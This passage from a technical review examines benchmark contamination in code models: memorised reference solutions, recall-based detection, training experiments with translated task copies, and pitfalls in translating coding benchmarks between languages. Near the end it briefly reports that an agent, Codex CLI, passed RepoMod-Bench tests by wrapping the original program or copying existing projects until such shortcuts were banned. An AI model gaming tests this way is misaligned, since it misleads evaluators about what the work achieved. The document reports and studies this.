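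| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other models | at most 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows roughly how much two programs share when they only follow the same specification. The specifications leave the internal design open, so an overlap of 98% is hard to explain except by memorisation.

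The overlap did not clearly help the models pass. Claude Fable 5's pass rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on its 30 high-overlap tasks than on the rest, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that reproducing much of the reference code is far from a guarantee of success. But with only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, each difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a 15-point benefit. The projects that models remember best may also be harder or easier than the others.

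In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) found less overlap. Their benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, which ask the agent to reorganise code without changing what it does, and 90 test-writing tasks. For solutions that passed, they compared the lines added by the agent with those added by the reference solution, dividing the number of lines in both by the number in either. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4 on refactoring, and between 0.08 and 0.11 on test writing.

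For patches of equal length, the average refactoring scores correspond to between a half and two-thirds of the added lines being shared, not a third to a half as Raghavendra and colleagues interpret them. For example, two patches of 100 lines with 67 lines in common score 67/133, or 0.50. This overlap need not indicate memory, because refactoring largely moves existing code and every correct solution will add many of the same lines. The low scores for test writing are more informative, since there are many ways to write a test.

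An average can also hide a few tasks that a model has memorised. In *E2E-SWE*, even Fable 5 stayed below 50% on 156 of the 186 tasks. The choice of models probably matters too, since Opus 4.6 had no high-overlap tasks in *E2E-SWE* either, and the models that did are newer than those in *SWE Atlas*. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not rule out contamination.

### Inferring what was in private training data

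Researchers can also test whether a model processes a benchmark's code as if it had seen it before. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) tried this on open models in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, using several collections of real bugs and their fixes. The best known is Defects4J, first released in 2014, which contains bugs from popular Java projects.

The two main measures were negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive token of a file, and five-gram accuracy, which is how often the model, given the preceding code, continues with exactly the right five tokens. CodeGen-Multi, a model with a 2022 cutoff, reached 82% five-gram accuracy on the bug-fixed files in Defects4J, and its negative log-likelihood there was 5.6 times lower than on new Java code. In one case it continued a solution word for word, including the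 comments.

Accuracy on benchmark code needs to be compared with accuracy on unseen code, because code is repetitive and models can predict some of it without having memorised it. On repositories from 2024, which the models had probably not seen, five-gram accuracy averaged 47% for Java and 48% for Python. Those repositories may also resemble the training data less than the well-known projects in the benchmarks do, which would make them harder to predict even if the models had memorised neither.

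Llama 3.1, the newest family of models in the study, showed only limited signs of memorisation. Ramos and colleagues attributed this to its much larger training set. That explanation does not hold in general, because Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 reproduced a lot of reference code two years later. Five-gram accuracy can also miss memorised code. One of Llama 3.1's outputs failed to match the reference only because it had a line break inside a bracket.

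Calculating log-likelihood requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies usually withhold. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses only a model's text output and the public history of each repository. It checks separately whether the repository was in the training data and whether the fix was already in the repository at the model's training cutoff.

For the repository, they search for pieces of code that recur within it but end in a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. They give the model the beginning and count how often it produces that word. If a model guesses correctly with probability P₀ in repositories it has not seen, the chance of at least k correct answers in n attempts is

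p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

If P₀ is 10%, a model that is guessing should get about 5 of 50 words right. Its chance of getting 12 or more right is 0.3%, so 12 correct answers would be strong evidence that the repository was in the training data. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

To check for the fix, *BenchChecker* compares it with the last version of the repository before the training cutoff, and runs the benchmark's tests when the comparison is unclear. This check does not involve the model, so *BenchChecker* detects probable contamination but does not show that the model memorised a particular fix. On three open models whose training data are known, the method scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four methods based on probabilities mostly scored close to 0.5.

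Wu and colleagues then removed from SWE-bench Verified the tasks they had classed as contaminated. The pass rate fell from 22.4% to 12.9% for the best entry using GPT-4, and from 78.8% to 74.7% for the leading entry in October 2025, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model. Wu and colleagues report these as relative drops of 42.5% and 5.2%, and conclude that newer models generalise better. But a stronger model can solve more tasks without having memorised them, so memorisation can add less to its score. The smaller drop therefore does not show that newer models remember less.

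The tasks left after filtering are also harder. Tasks that people had estimated at one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark and 14% of the filtered one. On tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, the top ten entries did about as well after filtering as before. On the one-to-four-hour tasks their scores fell by at least 20%, but only 21 to 25 of those problems remained. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the original 42 (45%) and 9 of the remaining 25 (36%), and two more successes would have raised the second figure to 44%. The fixes for the remaining tasks had often been removed or rewritten by the cutoff, and such code may be harder to repair.

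The study also helps explain why a model can fail a task even if it remembers the fix. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all of the top ten entries failed, although the fix had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them, the models edited the wrong part of the code, where a remembered fix would not help.

### Old code in new tasks

The correction for the language penalty assumes that models have not seen the post-cutoff tasks. Wu and colleagues tested that assumption on RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, using 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023. They chose three models whose training data, judging by their reported cutoffs, overlaps little with that period. They still found signs of memorisation in 78 repositories for CodeLlama, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o. These counts are 12% to 14% of the repositories, though Wu and colleagues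 give the share as approximately 15%.

Some of these may be false alarms, since the test's 5% significance threshold allows up to 29 among 580 repositories. But the main explanation is that new repositories contain old code. All three models recognised a repository that collects several Java teaching projects, one of which has been on GitHub in similar form since 2018. In a separate check on repositories created after a cutoff, reused code accounted for about 90% of the apparent errors.

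A new benchmark can contain old code. Ramos and colleagues found that CodeGen-Multi, which has a 2022 cutoff, was unusually good at predicting the fixed files in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the 2023 benchmark SWE-bench. Some of the fixes date from 2017. New wording does not solve the problem either. *E2E-SWE* has new specifications and tests, but several models had memorised the projects they were based on.

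If models partly remember the new tasks, the correction underestimates memorisation. Let Mₙ be the benefit of memory on the new tasks in the source language. If the same share t of the benefit survives translation for old and new tasks, subtracting the new gap from the old one leaves (1 − t)(M − Mₙ) instead of (1 − t)M. In the earlier example, the corrected figure was 5 points, so M was 10 if half the benefit survived translation. If memory also added 2 points to the Python score on the new tasks, M would be 12.

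Post-cutoff tasks can still be useful, since a repository with some reused code may also contain tasks that no model has seen. But researchers should date each task by when its solution first became public, not by the date of the benchmark or the repository. They can also search older code for copies, as Ramos and colleagues did when they compared their 2024 repositories with ones from 2022 and 2023 and removed duplicates. Running the same recall test on old and new tasks would show whether the new ones are less familiar to the model.

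## Training experiments that test whether memory crosses languages

Recall tests can show that a model remembers a Python solution, but not how much that memory helps when the model has to answer in another language. To measure this, researchers need to know what the model was trained on, so they add copies of a benchmark to the training data themselves. They can train one model on exact copies and another on translated copies, then compare the gains to estimate the carry-over share, meaning how much of the benefit of memorisation carries over between languages. Researchers need this estimate to interpret a translation test, because the test itself can't provide it.

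### Training on HumanEval in C

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind in 2023, using the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of CodeLlama, a family of open code models from Meta. They used a stronger language model to translate the HumanEval tasks and their solutions from Python into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then trained copies of CodeLlama on either the C version alone or all five translations together, and tested them on the original Python benchmark. Other copies were trained on reworded Python or on the test set itself.

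The share in this table is the gain from each kind of copy divided by the gain from the test set itself. For the 7B model and C, the share is (45.7 − 32.9) / (100 − 32.9), or 19%.

| Added training data | 7B score | 7B share | 13B score | 13B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | – | 36.0 | – |
| HumanEval in C | 45.7 | 19% | 48.2 | 19% |
| HumanEval in five languages | 59.8 | 40% | 67.1 | 49% |
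| HumanEval in reworded Python | 67.7 | 52% | 81.1 | 70% |
| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

After training on the five translations, the 13B model matched GPT-4's score at the time, 67.0, without having trained on a Python copy of the tasks. Taken at face value, about a fifth of the benefit of memorisation crossed from C to Python, and 40% to 49% crossed from the five languages together. In the earlier example, where the corrected figure was 5 points, the full benefit of memorisation would be about 6 points if 19% of it crossed between languages, and about 10 points if 49% did.

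The prompt used to make the C copies also asked for new variable names, reworded comments, new examples, useless extra statements and, where possible, a different algorithm. The reworded Python copies had much the same changes, so comparing against them better isolates the effect of language. C gave 37% of the reworded Python copies' gain for the 7B model and 27% for the 13B model, while the five languages gave 77% and 69%. A plain translation may therefore preserve more of the benefit than the table suggests.

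It is also unclear why five languages worked so much better than one. Yang and colleagues suggest that seeing several versions of a task teaches the model that they do the same job. But the mixture also contained five copies of each task instead of one, and some of its languages are closer to Python than C is. Yang and colleagues report scores only for C and the mixture, so we can't tell from them how much each of these factors contributed.

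The figures are also imprecise. The 7B model's gain from C is 21 of 164 tasks. If the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 3% to 35%, though a paired comparison would narrow it. The 13B model's identical share adds less confirmation than it seems to, because it comes from the same tasks and translations.

The experiment also runs in the opposite direction to a translation test, in which a model has seen the tasks in Python and has to solve them in C. A model that writes better Python than C will probably find it easier to turn remembered C into Python than the reverse, which would make the share lower in a real test. But the share could be higher if the translated benchmark keeps the English descriptions word for word, because they would cue the model's memory better than the reworded comments cued CodeLlama's.

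Finally, CodeLlama's score of 100% on the test set shows that it had memorised the set far more thoroughly than a model would after training on trillions of words that happened to include a few copies. The share could be different for weaker memorisation and for today's much larger models.

### Practice as an alternative explanation

CodeLlama may have improved after training on the C copies simply because it was trained on short programming exercises. Yang and colleagues have no control for this, since they neither trained a model on C code unrelated to HumanEval nor held out any HumanEval tasks to see whether scores on those rose too.

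Spiesberger and colleagues did include such controls when they trained Olmo 3 on half of MBPP, though all their copies were in Python. Before this training, Olmo 3 scored 46.4% on MBPP and 55.3% on HumanEval. Afterwards it scored:

| Copies used in training | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

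(The paper's introduction pairs the MBPP gains differently, but its results section agrees with these figures.)

The rewritten copies raised scores on the seen half by 8.7 points, which is 52% of the 16.6-point gain from exact copies and the same share as for CodeLlama 7B with reworded Python. But the rewritten copies also raised scores on the unseen half by 7.2 points, which cannot come from remembering those tasks. Subtracting the unseen-half gains leaves 1.5 points for rewritten copies and 14.2 for exact ones, which lowers the share to about 11%. This estimate is very rough because the 1.5 has a standard error of nearly 5 points, but it shows how much of an apparent carry-over share can come from practice.

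Training on rewritten MBPP tasks raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score by 11.7 points, almost as much as CodeLlama gained from C translations of HumanEval itself. Practice on similar tasks could therefore have been enough to produce CodeLlama's gain from C, though the comparison doesn't prove that it did. Olmo 3 also had some advantages, since its training examples were in Python and included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Practice is less likely to explain all of the 27 to 31 points that CodeLlama gained from translations into five languages.

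A better experiment would train a model on half of a Python benchmark and test it on both halves in Python and in C. In each language, subtracting the gain on the unseen half from the gain on the seen half would separate the benefit of having seen the tasks from the benefit of general practice. Dividing the result for C by the result for Python would estimate the share of the benefit from seen tasks that carries over from Python to C. No later study seems to have done this for programming languages, though several address parts of the question.

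### Which parts of a task the model has to see

In public code, a task's description and its solutions in different languages are often in separate files. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps a model to see these pieces separately in training. They distinguished four cases: the training data contain only a task's input, only its output, both but in separate places, or both together as a pair. In translation from Java to C#, for instance, the input is the Java code and the output is the C# code.

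For the experiments with planted copies, the researchers trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on 160,000 Java or 250,000 Python functions. They replaced some of these functions with an equal number of test items. As is usual for models of this size, they then fine-tuned each one on up to 100,000 examples of the task.

LLaMA and StarCoder were too large to retrain with planted copies, so Yang, Lin and colleagues searched the models' published training data for functions and built test sets of 100 items. For comparison, they renamed the variables and functions in the same items. The comparison is valid only if the renamed items are unfamiliar to the models and as hard as the originals.

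Scores in all these tests measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, not whether the code works. The percentages in the table are relative increases in those scores.

| Exposure | RoBERTa and GPT-2, fine-tuned | LLaMA and StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | No significant gain | No significant gain in translation; generation not tested |
| Output only | No significant gain | No significant gain in translation or generation |
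| Both, unpaired | No significant gain | No significant gain in translation; generation not tested |
| Both, paired | No significant gain | 6% to 22% higher in generation; translation not tested |

GPT-2 had stored the planted pairs. Without fine-tuning, its score for Java-to-C# translation on one of the two similarity measures was 34.8 with planted pairs and 21.0 without them. It also scored higher with planted pairs on the other translation and generation tasks. When it was fine-tuned on only 500 examples, the advantage was still visible after a few passes over them but faded with further training. A null result after heavy fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about models used without fine-tuning. Yang, Lin and colleagues did not repeat this test with RoBERTa. They attribute RoBERTa's null result partly to its training, which taught it to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a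 text.

The other null results are weak evidence that seeing a solution in one language is no help in another, because none of the four cases matches a translated benchmark. A translated benchmark gives the model an English description that it may have seen next to a Python solution, and asks for Java. A code translation task gives the model the Java program in the prompt, so remembering that program adds little. The nearest case is output-only exposure in code generation, where LLaMA and StarCoder had seen the code but not the newly written description, and did no better than on renamed code. This fits the idea that the description triggers recall of the solution. If so, keeping the description unchanged in a translated benchmark would matter a good deal.

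The comparison for the larger models also has a problem. In one unpaired test, LLaMA scored 24.8 on code from its training data and 26.5 on the renamed version, with very little variation over five runs. Familiarity is unlikely to have made LLaMA worse, so the renamed items were probably easier in some way. The paper gives a p-value of 1.000 for this difference, which implies a one-sided test for gains. If renaming can shift scores by 1.7 points on its own, it can hide a small benefit of exposure.

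### Remembering what code does

A memory can cross from Python to C only if the model retains something more general than the program's text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for this within single languages. They compared a model before and after it trained on a known set of code. They gave each version a function's signature and the code preceding the function, and had it write the rest.

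A coding agent then built an environment that could run both the original function and the model's version, and tried them on about ten inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if the later model's version behaved the same as the original on at least 80% of inputs, its text was not close to the original, and the earlier model's version did not pass the same test. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later Olmo 3 model reproduced these values in a differently organised function that matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the earlier model's function matched on none.

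For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this happened with 1.0% to 3.4% of functions, depending on the language and the source of the code. Rates were lower for the 7B version, at 0.7% to 2.8%, and for two older models, at 0.3% to 0.5%. The sample excluded functions without meaningful logic of their own. Some of these cases may reflect better programming ability instead of memory, because the later model had also trained on a lot of other code. Versions counted as different if they scored below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, so some could still share a lot of wording.

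Functional memorisation was associated with having many variants of a function in the training data. The Python functions that Olmo 3 reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. This is consistent with CodeLlama gaining more from five translations than from one, although popular functions may also be easier to write.

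Memorisation can also fail to carry over when a problem is changed within one language. Guan and colleagues trained the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Coder on CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting what short Python functions will do, and its score roughly tripled. They then tested it on rewritten versions, so the experiment ran in the same direction as a real test, from originals to variants. The trained model scored lower on the rewritten versions than on the originals, and with one rewriting method the training made almost no difference, which puts the carry-over share for that method near zero. Opoku and Banahene found the opposite with school maths problems, where training raised scores on paraphrases at least as much as on the exact wording. The share measured for one kind of task and one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to the share for another.

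### Translated copies in human languages

Researchers have tested translation between human languages more thoroughly. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions from three English benchmarks, MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and MathQA (maths). They translated each benchmark into seven languages and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on one translation at a time, with 36 passes over the data. They then tested the models in English.

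Their results cover clean models and models trained on the English questions, so the same calculation gives a carry-over share for each language. The table shows the lowest and highest shares.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4% (German) to 49% (Spanish) | 5% (Korean) to 46% (Spanish) |
| MathQA | 71% (Korean) to 95% (French) | 67% (Japanese) to 91% (French) |
| ARC-Challenge | −47% (Korean) to 62% (Italian) | −35% (Korean) to 61% (Chinese) |

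On MathQA, most of the benefit carried over to English, probably because the answer options are mostly numbers, which look the same in every language. On MMLU, the benefit carried over much better from French, Italian and Spanish than from Japanese or Korean. Yao and colleagues suggest that European languages share more word fragments with English or have more similar concepts. The negative shares on ARC-Challenge mean that training on some translations lowered the English score. Yao and colleagues attribute this to poor translations, which Llama 3 8B had produced itself.

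Practice could explain some of these gains, but a further test suggests memorisation. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the questions easier for a model that understands them, since the new options are often unrelated to the subject. The clean Llama model's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%. The score of the model trained on Spanish translations fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, as one would expect if it recognised all the options as answers it had learned.

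In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on English data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. All four models' English MMLU accuracy rose at every step, with total gains from 2.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B to 11.3 points for Mistral 7B. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that adding Arabic questions also increased the amount of training. Gemma 3 1B began at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of its rise to 28.4% may come from learning how to answer the questions at all. The researchers did not train a model on the English test questions, so the carry-over share cannot be calculated.

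The other benchmark, XQuAD, supplies a passage that contains the answer, so memory helps less. Three models ended with higher scores, but Mistral 7B's score fell from 0.30 with no Arabic data to 0.11 with all of it.

Programming languages could have higher or lower shares than these. A multiple-choice question requires the model to recognise an answer, while a coding task requires it to write a whole program that runs in the new language, which should make remembered answers less useful. But the numbers in MathQA stayed the same in translation, and a program's constants and the order of its steps can too.

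### Detecting translated copies

Translated copies that raise scores are also difficult to find. Yang and colleagues built the LLM decontaminator to detect them. It first turns the text of each benchmark item and each training item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and selects the training items whose embeddings are closest to each benchmark item's. It then prompts a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to check whether each selected item is a version of the benchmark item. The first stage keeps the cost down by limiting these checks to a handful per task.

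The test used 100 matching and 100 random pairs for each kind of copy. Its measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of copies a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Searching for matching runs of ten words scored 1 on exact copies and 0 on everything else. Embeddings from CodeLlama scored 0.90 on reworded Python but only 0.44 on C, below the 0.5 for guessing. The decontaminator scored 0.97 on C and 0.98 on JavaScript. However, random pairs are easy to reject, whereas real training data contain many tasks that are similar but not the same.

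In real data, the decontaminator flagged versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in a 4 GB sample of the Stack, and 26 in a sample of StarCoder's training data. Yang and colleagues describe these as rephrased samples, but the example they print from the Stack copies a HumanEval task and its solution word for word. The counts don't show how many of the copies were in other programming languages.

The decontaminator needs the training data, and methods that need only the model did badly on the human-language copies. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's published order than to a shuffled one. This test flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. Another method checks whether the model can continue a question with the exact answer options. On MMLU, Llama 3 reproduced 73% of the sampled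 word sequences after training on the English questions and 10% with no added training. After training on translations it reproduced at most 5%, so it appeared less contaminated than the model with no added training.

Abbas and colleagues propose looking instead for models that give the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose with exposure in all four models, but not in line with their scores. Mistral 7B's accuracy improved the most, but its agreement rose the least, from 24% to 31%. Gemma 3 1B reached 85% agreement but answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer on most questions.

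## How a coding task is translated and checked

Faults in the translation (E in the earlier algebra) can cause part of any gap. Even a sound translation can make a task easier or harder. The effect depends on how much the translator has to convert, which ranges from one function and its tests to a whole software project.

### Converting a function and its tests

A translator can leave out the reference solution, which is the hardest part of a HumanEval task to translate, because only the tests are needed to check a model's code. *MultiPL-E*, a system that translated HumanEval and MBPP into 18 languages, converts the signature, description and tests with a set of rules for each language. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2023) at Amazon used much the same method to convert MBPP into 12 other languages, and named the result MBXP.

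The `count_above` task from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose it has these tests:

```python
assert count_above([4, 9, 12], 8) == 2
assert count_above([], 3) == 0
```

Under MBXP's rules, the Java prompt would look roughly like this:

```java
class CountAbove {
    /**
     * Count the numbers in values that are greater than limit.
     * > CountAbove.countAbove([4, 9, 12], 8)
     * 2
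     */
    public static int countAbove(List<Integer> values, int limit) {
```

Java requires a type for everything, but the Python signature only declares `values` as a list. The converter therefore infers the types from the values in the tests. The first list contains whole numbers, which gives `List<Integer>`, and the expected answers 2 and 0 give a return type of `int`. If another test used the list `[5, 7.5]`, the converter would use a type general enough for both numbers. It also changes the names to Java's style and moves the description above the function, where Java programmers put it. Athiwaratkun and colleagues report that the model would not write anything when the description was below the signature.

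Each assertion becomes several lines of Java:

```java
int x0 = CountAbove.countAbove(Arrays.asList(4, 9, 12), 8);
if (!compare(x0, 2)) {
    throw new Exception("test case 0 did not pass");
}
```

The new signature gives the model information that the Python version lacks, since `List<Integer>` rules out decimals. The layout also differs from MBPP's original prompts, which have no signature, so Athiwaratkun and colleagues rewrote the Python tasks in the new format as well. The score on those rewritten tasks is the better baseline for computing a gap between languages, because the original MBPP score would include the effect of the layout.

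A translated prompt can also look too much like the original. Ruby signatures resemble Python ones so closely that models sometimes answered in Python. Adding three solved Ruby examples to the prompt raised the Ruby score of CodeGen-Multi 16B from 3.5% to 16.5%. Python examples raised its Python score only from 24.2% to 26.7%, so the gap halved from about 21 points to 10. The examples probably also taught the model some Ruby, which was not one of its main training languages. Even so, without the new prompt, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to memorisation.

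### Features with no direct equivalent

Some Python features have no close counterpart in the target language. One MBPP task asks for the most common words in a list, with their counts, so the expected output contains pairs such as `("pink", 6)`. The converter turns Python's tuples into lists, and a Java list that mixes words and numbers has to use `Object`, Java's most general type. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' example Java test compares results with the `equals` method, which treats a 32-bit 6 and a 64-bit 6 as unequal. Java's standard tool for counting items produces 64-bit numbers, so a natural Java solution that returned those counts unchanged would fail the test even though its answer was right.

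The same task has a less obvious problem. In its first example, "red", "green" and "orange" all occur four times, but the expected answer lists only four words, the last of which is "red". Python's `Counter` keeps tied words in the order they first appeared in, so a one-line Python solution passes. Java's usual hash map does not keep that order, so a straightforward Java solution may return "green" instead. In their published comment on this task, the reviewers say only that the description should have asked for four words. Athiwaratkun and colleagues conclude that their conversion adds no errors of its own. That is true in the sense that the Java test faithfully copies the Python one, but the task is harder in Java.

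Python and Java also differ in that Python integers can grow without limit, while Java's `int` stops at 2,147,483,647. Athiwaratkun and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that counts the ways to choose k items from n, and their Java solution alternately multiplies and divides. For n = 33 and k = 16, the answer is about 1.2 billion, which fits in an `int`, but the intermediate products reach about 18.7 billion. The Java program would therefore return a wrong number, while the same steps in Python would give the correct one. The solution still passes because the task's tests go no higher than n = 5. When tests do include large numbers, the extra care needed in Java is a genuine part of the language penalty.

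Python functions can also return `None` when there is no answer. Suppose the task asked for the first number above the limit, or `None` if no number qualifies. Java's `int` cannot be null, so the return type would have to be `Integer`, which can. Rust has no null, so the function would return an `Option`, and the tests would compare its result with `Some(9)` or `None`. The model could tell from that return type that an answer may be missing, which a Python signature without types does not show.

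### Translating by hand

People can translate tasks by hand, dealing with difficult cases one at a time. *CodeGeeX* (2023) introduced HumanEval-X, which translates the prompts, solutions and tests of all 164 HumanEval tasks this way into C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. With the Python originals, this makes 820 problem-solution pairs.

The translators adjusted the tests to each language's conventions. Python's `bin(5)` returns `0b101`, while the corresponding Java method returns `101`, so they removed the prefix from the Java tests. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, the nearest even number, while many other languages round it to 3, so the translators changed the expected values for those languages. Tests that kept Python's values would fail Java programs that used the standard rounding function. These changes make the tests fairer, though a model no longer has to produce exactly the same output in both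 languages.

The other advantage of HumanEval-X is that every task has a working solution in every language, which proves that the translated tests can be passed. But adding a language is laborious because it means rewriting 164 tasks, whereas a converter needs one new set of rules and can then process any benchmark in the same format.

### Programs that read input and print output

Translators can avoid function signatures altogether by having the model write a complete program that reads text and prints text. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, did this for LiveCodeBench. Its problems come from three competition sites, and those from AtCoder and Codeforces already had this form. Problems from LeetCode ask for a Python function, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote a converter for their tests and examples. It writes a list as numbers separated by spaces, and puts the number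 of rows before a table. The table `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]` becomes:

```
2
1 2 3
4 5 6
```

In this format, a test for `count_above` would supply the input lines `4 9 12` and `8` and require the output `2`. The same file works for programs in any of the benchmark's 12 languages, so there are no types to infer and no assertions to convert. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found no inconsistencies caused by a feature of one language. LiveCodeBench had already excluded tasks with several valid answers, because a plain text comparison could mark a correct answer as wrong.

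The format is more convenient in some languages than in others. A Python program can read a line of numbers in one short statement, while Rust needs more code. The usual C++ method of reading numbers one by one ignores line breaks, so it does not detect where a list of unknown length ends. But every language has the same limit of six seconds per test, and C++ generally runs much faster than Python, so a slow method may finish in C++ and time out in Python. This can make the language penalty for C++ negative.

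Multi-LCB has two features that a memorisation test needs. It includes Python in the same format as the other languages, which gives a proper baseline. It also keeps each problem's release date, so researchers can separately measure the gap between Python scores and scores in the other languages on problems released after a model's training cutoff.

This translation method is less good at disrupting memory, because the description stays word for word the same in all 12 languages and only the examples for LeetCode problems change their layout. The unchanged wording can still cue a memory of the solution, which probably raises the carry-over share. LeetCode's starter code is removed from the Python version too, so a remembered LeetCode solution needs changes even there. Competition sites also accept answers in many languages, and people post solutions in all of them. A model may therefore remember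 a C++ solution directly, in which case its pass rate in C++ is weak evidence of whether memories of Python code carry over.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Two recent benchmarks extend translation to entire projects and test only the finished program's external behaviour. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 tasks that go from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust.

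The agent receives four example runs, a short program that calls a public library, and an instruction not to read the library's code. It has to rebuild the parts of the library that the program needs, using the target language and no outside packages. The output must match exactly in about 40 runs on average.

Zhang and colleagues present the change of language as a defence against leakage, which is reasonable because an agent cannot simply write out a Python library it remembers. But they report no run in which agents rebuild the Python libraries in Python, so pass rates with and without the change of language cannot be compared. The best pass rates, 54.7% for JavaScript and 47.6% for Rust with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could include a large benefit from memory or none.

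Exact matching also tests how a program formats its output, not just the library's logic. Python prints the floating-point number one as `1.0`, while JavaScript prints `1`. The instructions do warn agents that the output must be identical to the last character. Zhang and colleagues found that about 40% of the code that ran produced output that did not match. They take this as a sign that code that runs is often incorrect, but some of those failures may come from formatting.

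Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMod-Bench*, chose 21 projects in eight languages, from 14 to 211,000 lines of code. All of them are command-line tools or web services, so the same 11,616 tests can check a version in any language. The agent gets the full source code and has to translate it. Li and colleagues hide the tests so that agents can't tailor their code to them, but they do not claim to prevent leakage from training data. They did not include a same-language run, which would mean little here because the agent could copy the source code.

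Changing the language does not protect against memorisation when the project already exists in the target language. One *RepoMod-Bench* task is to translate jq, a data-processing tool, from C to Go, and a model could have trained on gojq, a public Go version. No agent passed more than 50.9% of the tests for that task, so none reproduced gojq completely, but the score does not show how much any of them remembered.

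Agents can also take shortcuts that don't rely on memory. In a trial on ten projects, the agent Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests. But in five projects it wrote a wrapper that ran the original program, and in two it used outside libraries or copied existing projects. Li and colleagues then explicitly banned such shortcuts and report that the shortcuts stopped.

When a whole program is translated, a single mistake can also make most of the tests fail. One agent's translation of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, was off by one in its counts and passed 3.6% of the tests, while another agent's version passed 99.5%. The 11,616 tests therefore provide far less information than 11,616 independent tests would.

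### Checking the translation

The most useful check is to run a correct solution in the target language. Athiwaratkun and colleagues had no translated solutions, so they used a model to generate up to 10,000 attempts per task, sometimes with the Python solution in the prompt, and kept those that passed. This produced a passing solution for 96% of the JavaScript tasks and 93% of the Java tasks. The remaining 7% in Java may be faulty or too hard for a 2022 model. If all of them were impossible, a model that solved every task in Python would score 7 points lower in Java even if it had memorised nothing.

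A passing solution shows that the tests can be satisfied, but not that they catch mistakes. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* contains some odd scores for its Scala version of HumanEval:

| Model | Python | Scala |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| Amazon's 13B model | 22.6% | 4.4% |

OPT solved only one of the 164 tasks in Python, so it is unlikely to have written correct Scala for an eighth of them. Most likely, the Scala tests, or the software that ran them, let wrong programs pass. A fault like this makes E negative and can hide a gap.

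Weak tests are a milder form of the same problem. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) gives examples of code that passes the standard HumanEval-X tests but fails the stricter ones in EvalPlus, an extended version of HumanEval. EvalPlus existed only in Python until the study translated it into C++, Java and JavaScript. Comparing an EvalPlus score in Python with a HumanEval-X score in Java would understate the gap between the two languages, because the Python solutions would face harder tests.

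Human reviewers catch other kinds of fault. Athiwaratkun and colleagues asked annotators to check the Java and JavaScript tasks, and almost all the problems they found came from MBPP itself, such as vague descriptions and wrong expected answers. These faults lower scores in both languages, so their effect on the difference between the scores partly cancels out. Some effect may remain, because a memorised Python solution includes the details that a vague description leaves out.

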